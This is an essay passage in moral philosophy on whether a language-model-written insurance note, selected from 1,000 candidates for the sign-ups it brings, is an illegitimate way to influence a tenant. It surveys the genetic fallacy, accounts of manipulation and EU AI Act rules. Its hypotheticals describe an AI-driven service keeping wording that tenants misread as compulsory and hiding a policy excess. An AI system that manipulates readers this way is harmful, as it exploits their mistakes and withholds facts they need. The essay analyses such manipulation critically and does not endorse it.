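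Klement also accepts the reverse argument. If a process is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, its claims are probably false. He thinks people can seldom use this argument, because few processes are that bad. His exceptions include teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and people who trust an astrologer's very detailed predictions. To use the argument against the selected message, a critic would have to show that notes selected by sign-ups are usually false. That could be true if frightening falsehoods sold many more policies than accurate warnings did and the model wrote plenty of them, because selecting by sign-ups would then favour the falsehoods. But the critic would need evidence about the notes themselves, not just the fact that a system counted sign-ups.

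Many bad processes are merely haphazard. Klement's example is the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and is right about half the time. The fact that a belief came from an eight-ball may show that it is *unjustified*, at least on some accounts of justification, but not that it is *false*. Suppose a manager at the housing service believes that the landlord's insurance excludes the tenant's belongings, and believes it only because the note containing that claim sold the most policies. The manager has no good reason for the belief, but it is true, and a colleague could confirm it by reading the landlord's policy.

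In another of Klement's arguments, the fact that makes a belief true also caused it. If the adviser believes that the landlord's insurance covers only the building because she has read a policy that covers only the building, her belief must be true. Klement concedes that this argument is close to circular, since nobody could know that the fact caused the belief without already knowing the fact. This landlord's policy did not cause the selected message in this way, because the system never looked at the policy. The claim could still be reasonable to make. Klement describes someone who justifiably believes that the cat is on the mat, without seeing it, because it is usually there at that time of day. Landlords' insurance usually excludes tenants' belongings, and a writer who knew only that would have some justification for the claim.

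Occasionally a fact causes people to believe its opposite. Klement imagines mirrors that make a cat under the mat look as if it is on top. A dishonest insurer could do something similar by finding tenants in its records who already have contents insurance and writing only to them to say they have none, to sell them a second policy. Anyone who knew how the insurer chose its recipients could soundly infer from a letter's origin that it was false. But that inference depends on the insurer's method of choosing recipients, which the housing service does not share.

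The tenant does not know how her note came about. Klement, writing before the 2004 Olympics, was sure that Athens would host them but imagined having forgotten how he knew. Since he did not form such beliefs by consulting eight-balls, the best explanation was that he had read it somewhere reliable, so he was probably right. The tenant might similarly reason that a housing service would hardly write to her about her landlord's insurance unless somebody there knew what it covered. If she then learns that the service chose the note because it brought in sign-ups, she has a rival explanation, and her argument fails. Klement defends objections of this kind, even though they may look like the genetic fallacy, because the argument they attack was itself about origin. It would be sensible for the tenant to check the note, but wrong to conclude that it is false.

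### Causes and grounds

People often try to discredit a belief by naming its cause, as in "you just think that because your parents did". To assess such remarks, it helps to distinguish a belief's causes from its grounds, the reasons that might justify it, as White (2010) does at the start of *You just believe that because*. White believes that a man called Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. This memory is both part of the cause of his belief and his grounds for it. If he believed it only because he liked the idea of Tom having a son, his belief would have a cause but no grounds.

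So a cause discredits a belief only if it took the place of grounds. The note led the tenant to add up the cost of replacing her things and compare it with her savings, and the result is her grounds for thinking she needs insurance. Someone who told her, "You just think you need insurance because that note beat 999 others," might be partly right, since she might have thrown a duller note away. The skilful wording explains why she did the sum, but the total would have been the same if she had done it for some other reason.

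The case would be different if the winning note had been a picture of a burnt-out flat above a telephone number, and the tenant had rung the number in a fright. Fear would then have caused her belief that she needed a policy, and she might have no grounds for that belief. But the fault would lie in how the picture affected her, regardless of who sent it.

### Argument and testimony

In 1784 Sir James Johnston told Samuel Johnson that he ignored lawyers' arguments before the House of Commons because the lawyers were paid to speak. According to his biographer James Boswell, Johnson replied that "argument is argument" and that people cannot help taking account of a good one. But he said a listener could disregard testimony on learning that somebody had bought it. Crediting Francis Bacon, he compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument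 to an arrow from a crossbow, which strikes as hard "though shot by a child".

Fallacy Files makes the same distinction but separates an argument's premises from the reasoning that leads from them to a conclusion. The origin of a premise can be relevant to whether people should accept it, especially if it is a claim about history, but the origin of the reasoning is irrelevant to whether the conclusion follows. A known liar's argument may therefore be good if other people can confirm its premises, even though his word alone is weak evidence for them.

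Most practical messages mix the two, and the insurance note is no exception.

| Part of the note | How the tenant could check it | Does its origin affect how far she should rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord's insurance covers the building and not her belongings | Ask the landlord for a copy of the policy | Yes, until she has read the policy |
| Without contents insurance, she would have to pay for replacements after a fire or a burst pipe | Reason from what the landlord's policy covers, and find out whether anyone else, such as a negligent landlord, would have to pay | Partly |
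| Add up the cost of replacing the furniture, clothes and laptop | Look round the flat and look up prices | No, because this is an instruction and the figures are her own |
| Buy a policy if she could not easily pay that sum | Compare her savings with the total, and get quotes for a policy | Very little, once she has the quotes |

She therefore relies on the sender most for the claims about insurance, and the sender's history matters most there. She can add up the price of her own furniture without trusting anyone. How likely she should consider the claims she cannot check is a separate question, which depends on how often senders make such claims when they are true and when they are false.

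The tenant also relies on the unstated assumption that the note leaves out nothing important. The note does not mention the price of a policy or the excess, the first part of any loss that the policyholder has to pay. A paid lawyer has a motive to leave out awkward facts, and a system that counts sign-ups may well drop a sentence about price if it puts buyers off. Johnson's crossbow comparison does not address this problem, because an argument can be sound and still omit the fact that would have changed the listener's mind. The origin of a message can therefore be a good reason to look for what is missing from it. But the adviser's note does not mention the price either, so if the omission is a fault, both notes have it.

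Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, argues more generally in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the Blog of the APA, that people can ignore a belief's origin only if they have independent evidence for the belief. Someone who has the proof that there is no largest prime number need not worry about having been drunk when they learned it. At a séance with a Ouija board, by contrast, the participants rest their hands on a cup that moves between letters to spell out messages. Scientists explain this by tiny muscle movements that the participants do not notice making. The explanation does not logically rule out ghosts, but the moving cup was the only evidence for them, so little reason remains to believe in them.

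Boudry states his condition in terms of whether a belief is true, which isn't quite right. As a reader commented under the article, a proof reveals the truth without altering it. The condition makes better sense if it is about what people should believe. Once the tenant has read her landlord's policy, she is like the person with the proof, and it no longer matters that the service's system counted sign-ups and never checked facts. Before she reads it, she is closer to the people at the séance, though she has more reason to believe the claim, because it is ordinary and fits what landlords' insurance usually covers.

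Boudry concludes that something is wrong with the concept of the genetic fallacy itself, because it suggests that arguments from origin share a flaw in their form, when some are strong and others weak. He may go too far, because "Kekulé dreamed it, so it is false" is a bad argument and deserves a name. But he is right that the name does not help anyone tell the bad arguments from the good ones. Telling them apart requires asking what the origin is evidence of.

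### The verdict on the charge

Anyone who argues "This was optimized, so it is false" commits the genetic fallacy. So does anyone who argues "This was optimized, so its reasoning is bad", since the tenant can follow the reasoning herself. A more careful critic might say, "This was optimized, so don't rely on it to find out what your landlord's insurance covers." This advice about evidence isn't fallacious, but it doesn't imply that the service wronged the tenant by writing to her.

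A process-based theorist instead concludes that the selected message is an illegitimate way to influence her. The usual explanation of the genetic fallacy doesn't apply to this conclusion, because it relies on the fact that truth depends on what a claim says about the world. The two sides dispute whether legitimacy depends only on a message's content and effects. An objector could fill the gap with premise 2, but process-based theorists reject that premise, so the charge of fallacy begs the question against them. An objector who had already proved premise 2 would not need the charge.

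An argument from origin can be fallacious even when it is about right and wrong instead of truth. Boudry recounts that when Western countries were considering public smoking bans, the tobacco industry pointed out that Nazi Germany had passed the first one. That argument was about whether a policy was acceptable, and it was still a fallacy, because neither the evidence that smoking is harmful nor a later parliament's right to act on it depends on the Nazis.

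But suppose that a dictator decrees a smoking ban in one country, and an elected parliament passes an identically worded ban in another. Many people would say that the dictator's ban lacks some legitimacy that the parliament's has, even if the two save the same number of lives. They may be wrong, but they have not made a logical mistake. They object to how the dictator's ban came into force, whereas the tobacco industry complained about who had first thought of smoking bans. Who drafted the insurance note is likewise a separate question from why the service sent it to this tenant. Condemning the note merely because a language model wrote it would be like condemning smoking bans because the Nazis had them. A process-based theorist usually objects to the reason for sending it, and that objection needs a different answer.

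Juries provide a closer comparison. Suppose two juries hear the same evidence against two equally guilty defendants. One jury weighs the evidence, the other tosses a coin, and both return a guilty verdict. The second defendant has a serious complaint about how his verdict was reached, even though it is correct, and he does not commit the genetic fallacy by making it.

An objector can reasonably reply that in both of these examples we can say why the history matters. Citizens have a claim to some say in the laws they live under, and a defendant has a right to a jury that considers the evidence. The critic of the selected message has not yet named anything comparable that the service owed the tenant. If the service had picked the note because it was the shortest of the 1,000, or because it was on top of the pile, hardly anyone would think it had wronged her by sending her those 60 words. Until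 process-based theorists explain why picking the note for its sign-ups is worse, their condemnation is arbitrary, even though it is not fallacious.

Those who condemn a message by its origin might answer that objectors must also explain why only reasons and effects should count, since this is not obvious. This is a fair reply to the strong version of the objection, which lying already makes hard to defend. It is less effective against the modest version, that optimization alone is not enough to condemn a message. Most facts about how a message came about, such as the day of the week someone wrote it, make no moral difference, so anyone who singles one out has to explain why it does.

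The note is true and well argued, so the explanation can't be that it is false or badly argued. It also can't be only that the tenant is mistaken about how the service chooses its letters, because the service could correct that mistake. The explanation would also have to account for an adviser who notices that tenants ignore her notes about insurance, moves the part about the burst pipe nearer the beginning, and keeps the change because more of them now buy a policy. She too has chosen her words for their effect, which she has measured roughly, but few people would think she had wronged the next tenant to receive them.

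## The reply from what the sender knows

The adviser who moved the burst pipe nearer the beginning of her note learned that the note now sold more policies, which gave her no reason to stop using it. Testing can also reveal that a phrase sells policies because people misunderstand it. A critic of the selected message can argue that a sender who keeps using the phrase after learning this knowingly relies on a misunderstanding, which the adviser never did, even if the words are the same.

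One change to the insurance example shows how this could happen. The note tells the tenant to "buy a policy" if she could not easily pay for replacements. The adviser means this as advice, but suppose that some tenants take it as an order because it comes from a housing service. The service asks the 200 buyers in its second round of tests why they bought a policy, and 80 say they thought their tenancy required it. The service then tries a version with an extra sentence explaining that contents insurance is optional. When only 125 out of 5,000 tenants buy, it goes back to the original 60 words.

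Suppose too that this tenant is one of the people who misread the phrase. Whichever note she receives, she buys a policy because she thinks she has to. A content-based theorist will say that the two notes are equally bad. Their effect on her is equally bad, but she has a complaint against the service that she doesn't have against the adviser. The adviser could honestly tell her, "I would have put it differently if I had known how it sounded," whereas the service did know and had a clearer version ready. The service is much like the marketer who knows that his product won't cure baldness, except that everything in its note is true.

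If this is right, the changed example is another counterexample to the strong version of the objection, which says that origin never matters. It doesn't count against the modest version, because that version already makes an exception for senders who exploit a reader's mistake.

### Noggle's account of manipulation

The philosopher Robert Noggle has an influential theory that whether influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer thinks. In a 1996 paper, he compared a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should fit what the person believes she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. Manipulating her means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

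Since people disagree about the ideal settings, Noggle had to say whose ideals count. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) reconstructs his reasoning. Noggle thought an objective standard unpromising because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. He rejected the target's own standard because influencers may not know it, and so could not tell whether they were manipulating her. He therefore chose the influencer's standard. In Werner's formulation, one person manipulates another by intentionally influencing her attitudes so that they fall further short of what the influencer considers ideal for her. This makes manipulation like lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes.

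The theory distinguishes the two senders in the changed example. The service sends the note partly to make tenants believe that their tenancies require insurance, which it knows is false. The adviser has no such aim. Under the theory, an attempt is enough for manipulation, so the service acts manipulatively even towards a tenant who reads the note correctly, just as a liar still lies when the listener doesn't believe him.

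The service might protest that it wanted sales and didn't want to confuse anybody. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, points out that Noggle's early account leaves unclear whether a manipulator must aim at a faulty state of mind as such, or only at a particular state of mind that happens to be faulty. Klenk describes a cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat well, and at most accepts as a side effect that they choose the food for no good reason. Klenk thinks this is still manipulation, and therefore that Noggle's account misses some cases.

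The service has a weaker excuse than the manager. When it corrected the misreading, it lost 75 of its 200 sales, so it knows that many of its sales depend on the misreading. If only two buyers had misread the phrase, and the service had kept it because it was short, the confusion would have been a side effect, though the service would still have had some reason to reword the phrase.

Noggle's 1996 account is also lenient towards people with sincere but appalling views. Noggle accepted that a racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone if he believes the fear is appropriate. Werner imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group to frighten her, because he thinks she ought to be afraid. He also imagines Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve Egon's interests. Egon can deceive people and play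 on their emotions without moving them away from what he considers ideal, so he never counts as a manipulator.

An insurer that had convinced itself that all tenants should be terrified of fire would escape condemnation in the same way. Werner concludes that the account must depend partly on whether the influencer's beliefs about other people's ideal states are valid. This is a good reason not to make the sender's own opinion the only test, but it supports condemning more senders than Noggle does. It doesn't clear the service, which knows that its tenants are making a mistake.

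Noggle later tried to extend the same theory to pressure. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he defines manipulation as trying to get someone to make a mistake. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if its target acts akratically, or against her better judgment, as when a parent gives in to nagging and buys a phone that she still thinks is a bad idea. Noggle defends this "Mistake Account" in a 2025 book, and Michigan Publishing's *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) lists a new paper by him on its four main elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether his explanation of pressure will convince people. It also reports a doubt that the badness of a mistake can explain why manipulation so often feels like a violation.

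According to the encyclopedia's summary, the 2025 theory treats manipulation as influence that *operates* by inducing a mistake, whereas the 2020 paper described it as an *attempt*. Read literally, the newer wording describes how a message works on its reader. If the tenant buys a policy because she misreads "buy a policy", then the adviser's note operates by the same mistake as the service's. The older definitions therefore support the reply from knowledge more clearly than the newer one does.

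### Leaving out the same fact

A sender can exploit what a reader doesn't know as well as what she misreads. The insurance note, for example, doesn't mention the excess. Suppose the policies on sale near the tenant have an excess of £500. The adviser doesn't know this, but the service does. It tested a version of the note that mentioned the excess, found that fewer people bought a policy, and took the sentence out.

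Breakey (2023) begins *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* with a similar omission. Anna, who strongly supports abortion rights, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him wary of her position. She thinks the facts don't justify that wariness, so she avoids mentioning them. Everything she does tell him is true, and she believes what she is arguing for.

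Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions:

1. The persuader aims to persuade someone of a claim.
2. She holds the claim to be true and rationally justifiable.
3. She knows of accurate information that she suspects the other person might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves that information out because she is concerned that it could mislead him into rejecting the claim.
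5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

The adviser doesn't meet the third condition, because she can't suppress a fact she has never heard of. Breakey adds that a persuader has "no positive duty to scour their mind" for such evidence. The service does meet the third condition. If it sincerely believes its tenants need insurance, and hides the excess because it thinks they would be unwise to let the figure put them off, it meets the second and fourth conditions too.

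The fifth condition depends on what tenants expect. People know that salespeople present one side, and Breakey thinks this warning makes a charge of manipulation harder to sustain. He considers doctors a more ambiguous case. Patients may expect a doctor to concentrate on the science, but also to raise anything that would matter to their decision. A housing advice service is closer to the doctor than to the salesperson, at least if it presents its letters as advice.

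A service with no opinion on whether its tenants need insurance would fail the second condition of Breakey's definition, so it would not be rationally manipulating anyone. That is no defence, since Breakey doesn't claim that conduct outside his definition is acceptable. The service would be harder to excuse than Anna, who at least believes that she is leading Bob to the truth.

Since the conclusion may well be true, Breakey has to explain what is wrong with rational manipulation. He argues that it disregards the other person's consent, their ability to reason, and their right to run their own life. It also fails what he calls a "sunlight test", because it works only if the other person doesn't know about it. The resulting belief may not last. A tenant who learns about the £500 excess only after a pipe bursts may regret buying the policy and stop trusting the service, even if buying it was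 sensible.

An objector will point out that both notes still leave the tenant equally uninformed. But Breakey's argument concerns who decides what she gets to consider. The service judged that she would give the excess too much weight and decided for her that she should not consider it, whereas the adviser made no judgment about the excess.

Breakey doesn't treat every deliberate omission as manipulation. A persuader with little space may leave out a contrary fact to make room for what she considers her best arguments. This excuse can apply to a 60-word note, but it is weaker for long or repeated messages. Someone writing for a wide audience also can't address every reader's concerns. She may still be manipulating her readers if she knows that many of them would consider a fact relevant and withholds it so that they will accept her thesis.

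Testing makes these excuses harder to use. Most authors can only guess which facts would change their readers' minds, but a service that has tried a sentence about the excess on 5,000 tenants has much better evidence. Optimization can therefore add to a sender's responsibilities by adding to what the sender knows. But an adviser who leaves out the excess because 20 years of conversations have taught her that people lose interest when they hear about it does the same thing as the service, without having tested anything.

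### Threats and the EU's ban on manipulative AI

Criminal law sometimes treats identical messages differently because of what their senders understood. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the state had charged a man with sending messages that caused serious emotional distress and would have caused it in a reasonable person. He argued that his messages were not "true threats", which the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not protect. The state courts had convicted him under a test based only on how reasonable observers would understand the words in context.

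The Supreme Court voted seven to two to set aside the state court's judgment. SCOTUSblog's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) reports that the state has to prove the defendant had "some subjective understanding" of the statements' threatening nature. Recklessness is enough. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, that means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. Two people could therefore send the same words and frighten their recipients equally, but the state could convict only the one who was aware of the risk.

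The decision gives the reply less support than this result suggests. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the Court's opinion, reasoned that a purely objective test would lead other people to avoid saying harmless things for fear of being misunderstood and jailed. That is a reason to be careful about punishing speakers, but it doesn't imply that an unwitting threat is more acceptable to receive.

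Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The technique must also appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

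The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation does not require anyone to have intended the manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says this about the ban, and DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, draws the same point from the European Commission's draft guidelines. Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and that the guidelines, which the Commission adopted two days later, are not binding.

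Knowledge could still be relevant as evidence. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission asks for an objective assessment of likely effects, given the circumstances and the available information. On that approach, a company's test results could count against it even if no manager had looked at them.

The Act and *Counterman* differ partly because they serve different purposes. A criminal court has to decide whether to punish a particular person, so it has an obvious reason to consider what that person understood. The Act keeps certain systems out of use, and a system can do serious harm without anyone planning it. The Act would not apply to a note that an adviser wrote herself, even if it had the same words and effect as a system's. But this is a rule about a class of technology, like Tarsney's stricter standard for AI-generated content, and it doesn't show that the reader is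 treated worse in one case than in the other. The insurance note probably wouldn't break the rule either, since one unnecessary household policy is hardly significant harm.

### Knowing that a message works without knowing why

In the original example, the service doesn't ask buyers why they bought a policy. Its count of 200 buyers would be the same whether all 200 did the sum and found that they needed insurance or 80 of them thought they had no choice. Reward models like those Hackenburg and colleagues used have the same limitation, because a score that predicts how persuasive a reply will be need not come with an explanation.

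Even the comparison between two versions can mislead. If a note that mentions the excess sells fewer policies, the reason may be that tenants dislike the excess, that the word confuses them, or that the note has become too long to finish. A service that drops the sentence without knowing the reason has made the note sell better, but has not yet decided to keep tenants uninformed. The reply from knowledge therefore gives no grounds for condemning the selected message as the original example describes it.

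The adviser can acquire the knowledge without running any tests. Suppose she sends her note on Monday, and on Friday the tenant rings to say she bought the policy because she thought her tenancy required it. The adviser didn't exploit that confusion on Monday, because she didn't know about it and Noggle's 1996 test applies to what the influencer thinks at the time. But the adviser now has good reason to tell the tenant that insurance is optional, while there may still be time to cancel. If she sends the same 60 words to another tenant the next week because confused people buy more policies, she is doing what the service did in the changed example, even though nobody has optimized the words.

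Forwarding separates a message's history from its sender's knowledge in the opposite way. Suppose a friend of the tenant receives the message that was selected from 1,000 candidates, finds it sensible, and forwards it to help her. A critic who thinks that optimization makes a message illegitimate no matter who sends it would have to say that the friend has sent her something illegitimate, which is hard to believe. If the reply from knowledge is right, the friend has done nothing wrong, even if the tenant misreads the message.

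The service may still be at fault for what the friend passed on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Joel Rudinow in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer sincerely asks the hospital to admit him, and its rules oblige the psychiatrist to agree, though she isn't fooled. The encyclopedia says the man seems to have manipulated the psychiatrist as well as the officer. Likewise, a service that knew about the misreading and designed its note for tenants to share would be exploiting readers through their friends.

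Companies can also deliberately avoid learning how their messages work. Suppose an insurer receives a few complaints from people who thought its policy was compulsory. An analyst suggests asking 200 buyers a single question, whether they thought so too. The manager refuses, so that nobody can say later that the company knew. If the reply condemned only senders who know exactly how their messages work, the company would escape condemnation because the manager refused.

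The reply can avoid this by including recklessness, as the Supreme Court did in *Counterman* and as Marcia Baron does in her account of manipulation. The manager knows there is a substantial risk that the message works by misleading people, and he chooses to keep using it. He is responding to what he knows, even though he has arranged not to know more. This is a small and reasonable extension of the reply.

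This reply doesn't cover a company that has had no complaints and has never wondered why its messages work. Such a company may be careless, particularly if asking would take almost no effort, and carelessness can be a serious fault in an organization that writes to thousands of people. But it isn't knowingly exploiting anyone. Condemning it requires a different argument, such as Klenk's, which is about whether the sender cared how the message worked.

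### Whose knowledge counts when nobody reads the text

It is clear whose knowledge matters when an adviser writes a note, but much less clear when a company deploys a language model that writes the message and nobody reads it before the tenant does. An engineer may know how the company trained the model but nothing about this message, and a manager may know the sign-up rate without ever having seen the words.

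Knowledge within a company can also be scattered. One team might interview buyers and report that 80 out of 200 misread "buy a policy", while the team that runs the system for sending the letters never receives the report. No single person both knows about the misreading and chooses to use it. Concluding that the company didn't know would be too lenient, since it commissioned the interviews and could have passed on the results. A fairer rule would count as the company's knowledge whatever its staff discovered at work and any risk they consciously decided not to investigate.

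That rule doesn't cover cases in which nobody has discovered anything. Training might push a model towards phrases that tenants misread, because those phrases sell, without producing any record of the reason. Training of this kind doesn't by itself show that the model represents the reader's mistake, let alone that it intends to use it, so it doesn't support the response that the model itself has the knowledge.

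The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several solutions that philosophers have proposed to this problem. One is that technologies manipulate people only in a looser sense of the word, or that they exert "manipulation-like" influences. Another traces the manipulation to the designer without requiring intent, so that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from behaving manipulatively. Both proposals keep a connection with human responsibility, but the second does not require anyone to have known what the messages were doing.

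*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* separates manipulated behaviour from manipulative behaviour. It argues that an injustice explains why someone's behaviour is manipulated, and that the injustice need not involve anyone's intentions. On this view, a tenant could be manipulated by a system even if no one set out to manipulate her. This may be the best description of some harms from unread messages, but a critic who applies it to the insurance note would have to identify the injustice. That is easy if tenants are buying policies because they wrongly fear losing their homes, but not if they are buying on the basis of a calculation.

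The reply from knowledge therefore covers only some AI-written messages, and it condemns how people use what they know in those cases. The same tests can help a sender exploit a misreading or discover and correct it. An adviser who never asks how tenants understand her note might go on confusing them for years. After its interviews, the service could have kept the sentence saying that insurance is optional and accepted 125 sales instead of 200. It could then have tested another 1,000 versions, all containing that sentence and the size of the excess, and sent out whichever sold the most policies. Its letters would have been as thoroughly optimized as before, but it would no longer have been using a mistake it knew its tenants were making.

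## The reply from the dispositions the sender reveals

A service that never asks why its note sells is not exploiting any mistake it knows about, so the reply from knowledge gives no reason to condemn it. A critic can still object to what the service was ready to do. Suppose the tenant had been a student whose parents' policy already covered her belongings. On learning this, the adviser would have written something else or nothing, but the service would have sent the same 60 words. And if the version claiming that the law requires insurance had brought in more sign-ups, the service would have sent that one instead. According to this reply, the selected message is illegitimate, even though it is true and useful, because it comes from a disposition to send whatever works.

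This can be right only if someone can treat people badly while giving them nothing but good reasons. The best-known argument that this is possible uses the examples of politicians, doctors and a very patient liar.

### Gorin on manipulating people with good reasons

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities, meaning her abilities to assess her beliefs, weigh her options and act on her own judgment. He goes through the possible meanings of "bypass" and "subvert", and for each one he describes a case of manipulation that the definition misses.

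In the case he calls Election, Jones is running for President of the United States and needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture in support of his policies, although he is very sceptical that God exists. If the quotations win him votes, he has plausibly manipulated those voters, but he hasn't bypassed their reasoning. He expects them to conclude that he is like them and that this is a reason to vote for him, and his plan would fail with voters who couldn't draw that conclusion.

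Perhaps Jones subverted their reasoning instead. One way to do that is to put people in a state where they can't think properly, as officials might by frightening the public into accepting a law that enriches the officials' friends. Gorin gives the counterexample of a doctor whose 90-year-old patient demands a scarce treatment that he has already decided not to give her. He truthfully tells her the death rate instead of the survival rate, and she "refuses" the treatment. He has manipulated her by using a bias she already had, without putting her in any unusual state.

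A broader definition covers the doctor. On this definition, to subvert someone's reason is to prevent it from serving its function, which is to help her achieve her own ends. Gorin's counterexample is Lucrative Suicide. Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God his life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, collects the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over calmly, accepts them and kills himself. James did not hinder his reasoning at any point, since the conclusion followed from what Jacques already believed.

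Defenders of the older view can still say that Jacques had no good reason to die, whatever he believed, and that James exploited his mistake. To answer them, Gorin needs a manipulator who offers reasons that really are good. He starts from Claudia Mills's remark that manipulators judge reasons by how well they work, and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin points out that people who care only about what works will also use good reasons whenever those work best.

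Gorin gives two examples. In Global Warming, Candidate Green runs for President solely to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but she knows she would lose if she made this the centre of her campaign. She asks polling experts which other policies are popular, adopts them whether or not she supports them, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin stipulates that these policies were also the right ones, so the people who voted for her because of them had good reasons. In Trust Me, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to earn your trust, but he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin says that if you found his journal a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along.

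Both verdicts are plausible, but both cases involve a hidden plan as well as good reasons. Green conceals how much of her presidency she will devote to a policy that most of her voters oppose, and the patient liar is preparing a lie. Without these plans, the verdicts are less secure. If Green had no cause of her own, adopted the right policies because they were popular, and carried out every one of them, people might call her an opportunist, but it would be less obvious that she had manipulated anybody. The housing service resembles this version of Green, since it wants sign-ups and has no further plans for the tenant.

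Klenk's example of the insincere environmentalist is closer to the selected message than either of these examples. Even so, many people will want to know whether she protects the environment once she is elected.

Gorin's moral conclusion is only that if manipulation is morally problematic, then giving people good reasons sometimes is too. In a note, he denies that manipulation is always wrong, or even that there is always something to be said against it. His example is a doctor who words the facts so that a severely depressed patient makes the decision she would make if she were well.

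### The indifference view

In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk turns Gorin's observation into a definition. Influence is manipulative when it is aimed at a goal, which rules out accidents, and when the aim of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the influencer's choice of means. Trying to be effective is not a fault in itself. Someone who shouts "Hold the door!" wants the shout to work, and so does everyone who gives advice. Manipulators differ because they don't choose their means in order to reveal reasons. They would use good reasons, bad reasons or none, depending on which worked. Klenk imagines a political trickster who discovers that voters are rational and well informed. The trickster would switch to rational arguments at once, but Klenk thinks he would still be manipulating people.

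The definition fits the insurance system well. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, discusses a similar tool that tests rival website designs on visitors and automatically adopts the winner. The site's owner may only want more sales, but the winning design may contain a trick the owner never thought of. Klenk says the owner may then be acting manipulatively through indifference to how the design works. In this example, though, there is something wrong with the design itself, whereas the selected message contains no trick.

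We can apply this definition without knowing whether a computer system has intentions, because Klenk lets functions stand in for aims. For example, some subscriptions are easy to start and exhausting to cancel. The function of the cancellation page is to keep customers paying, and this explains its design even if no employee set out to trap anyone. Similarly, YouTube's "watch next" system has the function of keeping people watching. On Klenk's account, whether a video gives viewers any reason to watch it does not help explain why the system offers it.

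Klenk compares manipulators with bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who means to communicate something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk regards manipulation as a broader category than bullshit. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. The smell is neither true nor false, but the agent chose it for its effect on buyers.

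The comparison with bullshit helps explain how a message with no falsehoods could be objectionable, since bullshit can be true. It also suggests a limit to the complaint. A student who bluffs his way through an exam question and happens to be right hasn't shown any knowledge, but a friend who copies his answer still learns something true. An objector can describe the selected message in the same way, as a good message whose sender deserves no credit for it.

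### Manipulation by machines

Pepp, Sterken and colleagues also define manipulation without mentioning intentions, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's book, but their approach leads to a different verdict on the insurance note. They begin with definitions that describe only the influence. Barnhill, for example, defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of ideals, in ways that are probably not in her interest.

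Taken alone, this covers too much. Pepp and her colleagues imagine Jane, who has been afraid of stepping on cracks in the pavement since she learned a rhyme about them as a child. One day she mistakes a thin, straight streak of mud for a crack. The mud gives her a false belief, a groundless fear and an awkward walk, but it isn't manipulating her. They therefore add that a thing's behaviour or features count as manipulation only if they occur partly because they tend to have such an influence. Jane's fear of cracks has nothing to do with why the mud looks as it does. Facebook's advertising algorithm, by contrast, shows a user an advertisement because she is likely to respond to it.

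This condition makes history matter. If a neighbour who knew about Jane's fear painted a line the same shape as the mud to make her jump, he would meet the condition and the mud would not, although Jane would see and feel the same thing in both cases. This gives some support to process-based views, but an objector can reply that mud isn't a message and has no sender.

Pepp and her colleagues also require, as a second condition, that the influence be of the harmful kind Barnhill describes. The insurance note leads the tenant to a true belief and a sensible purchase, so their account would clear the selected message, while Klenk's would condemn it. The accounts differ because Klenk asks only why the sender chose the means, and treats the quality of the result as a separate matter. Leaving intentions out of the definition therefore doesn't settle the dispute in the critic's favour.

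Pepp and her colleagues also favor their approach for a practical reason: regulators would often misjudge people's intentions, and could more easily assess what an influence does and what keeps it going. They are less interested in what "manipulation" already means than in which concept would be most useful, and they don't claim to have shown that theirs is the right one.

### Comparing a message with one written to inform

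Klenk suggests a way to detect indifference from the outside. We work out what a system would have produced for this user, in this situation, if it had aimed to reveal reasons to her, and compare that with what it did produce. He says a discrepancy could be a sign of indifference and therefore of manipulation.

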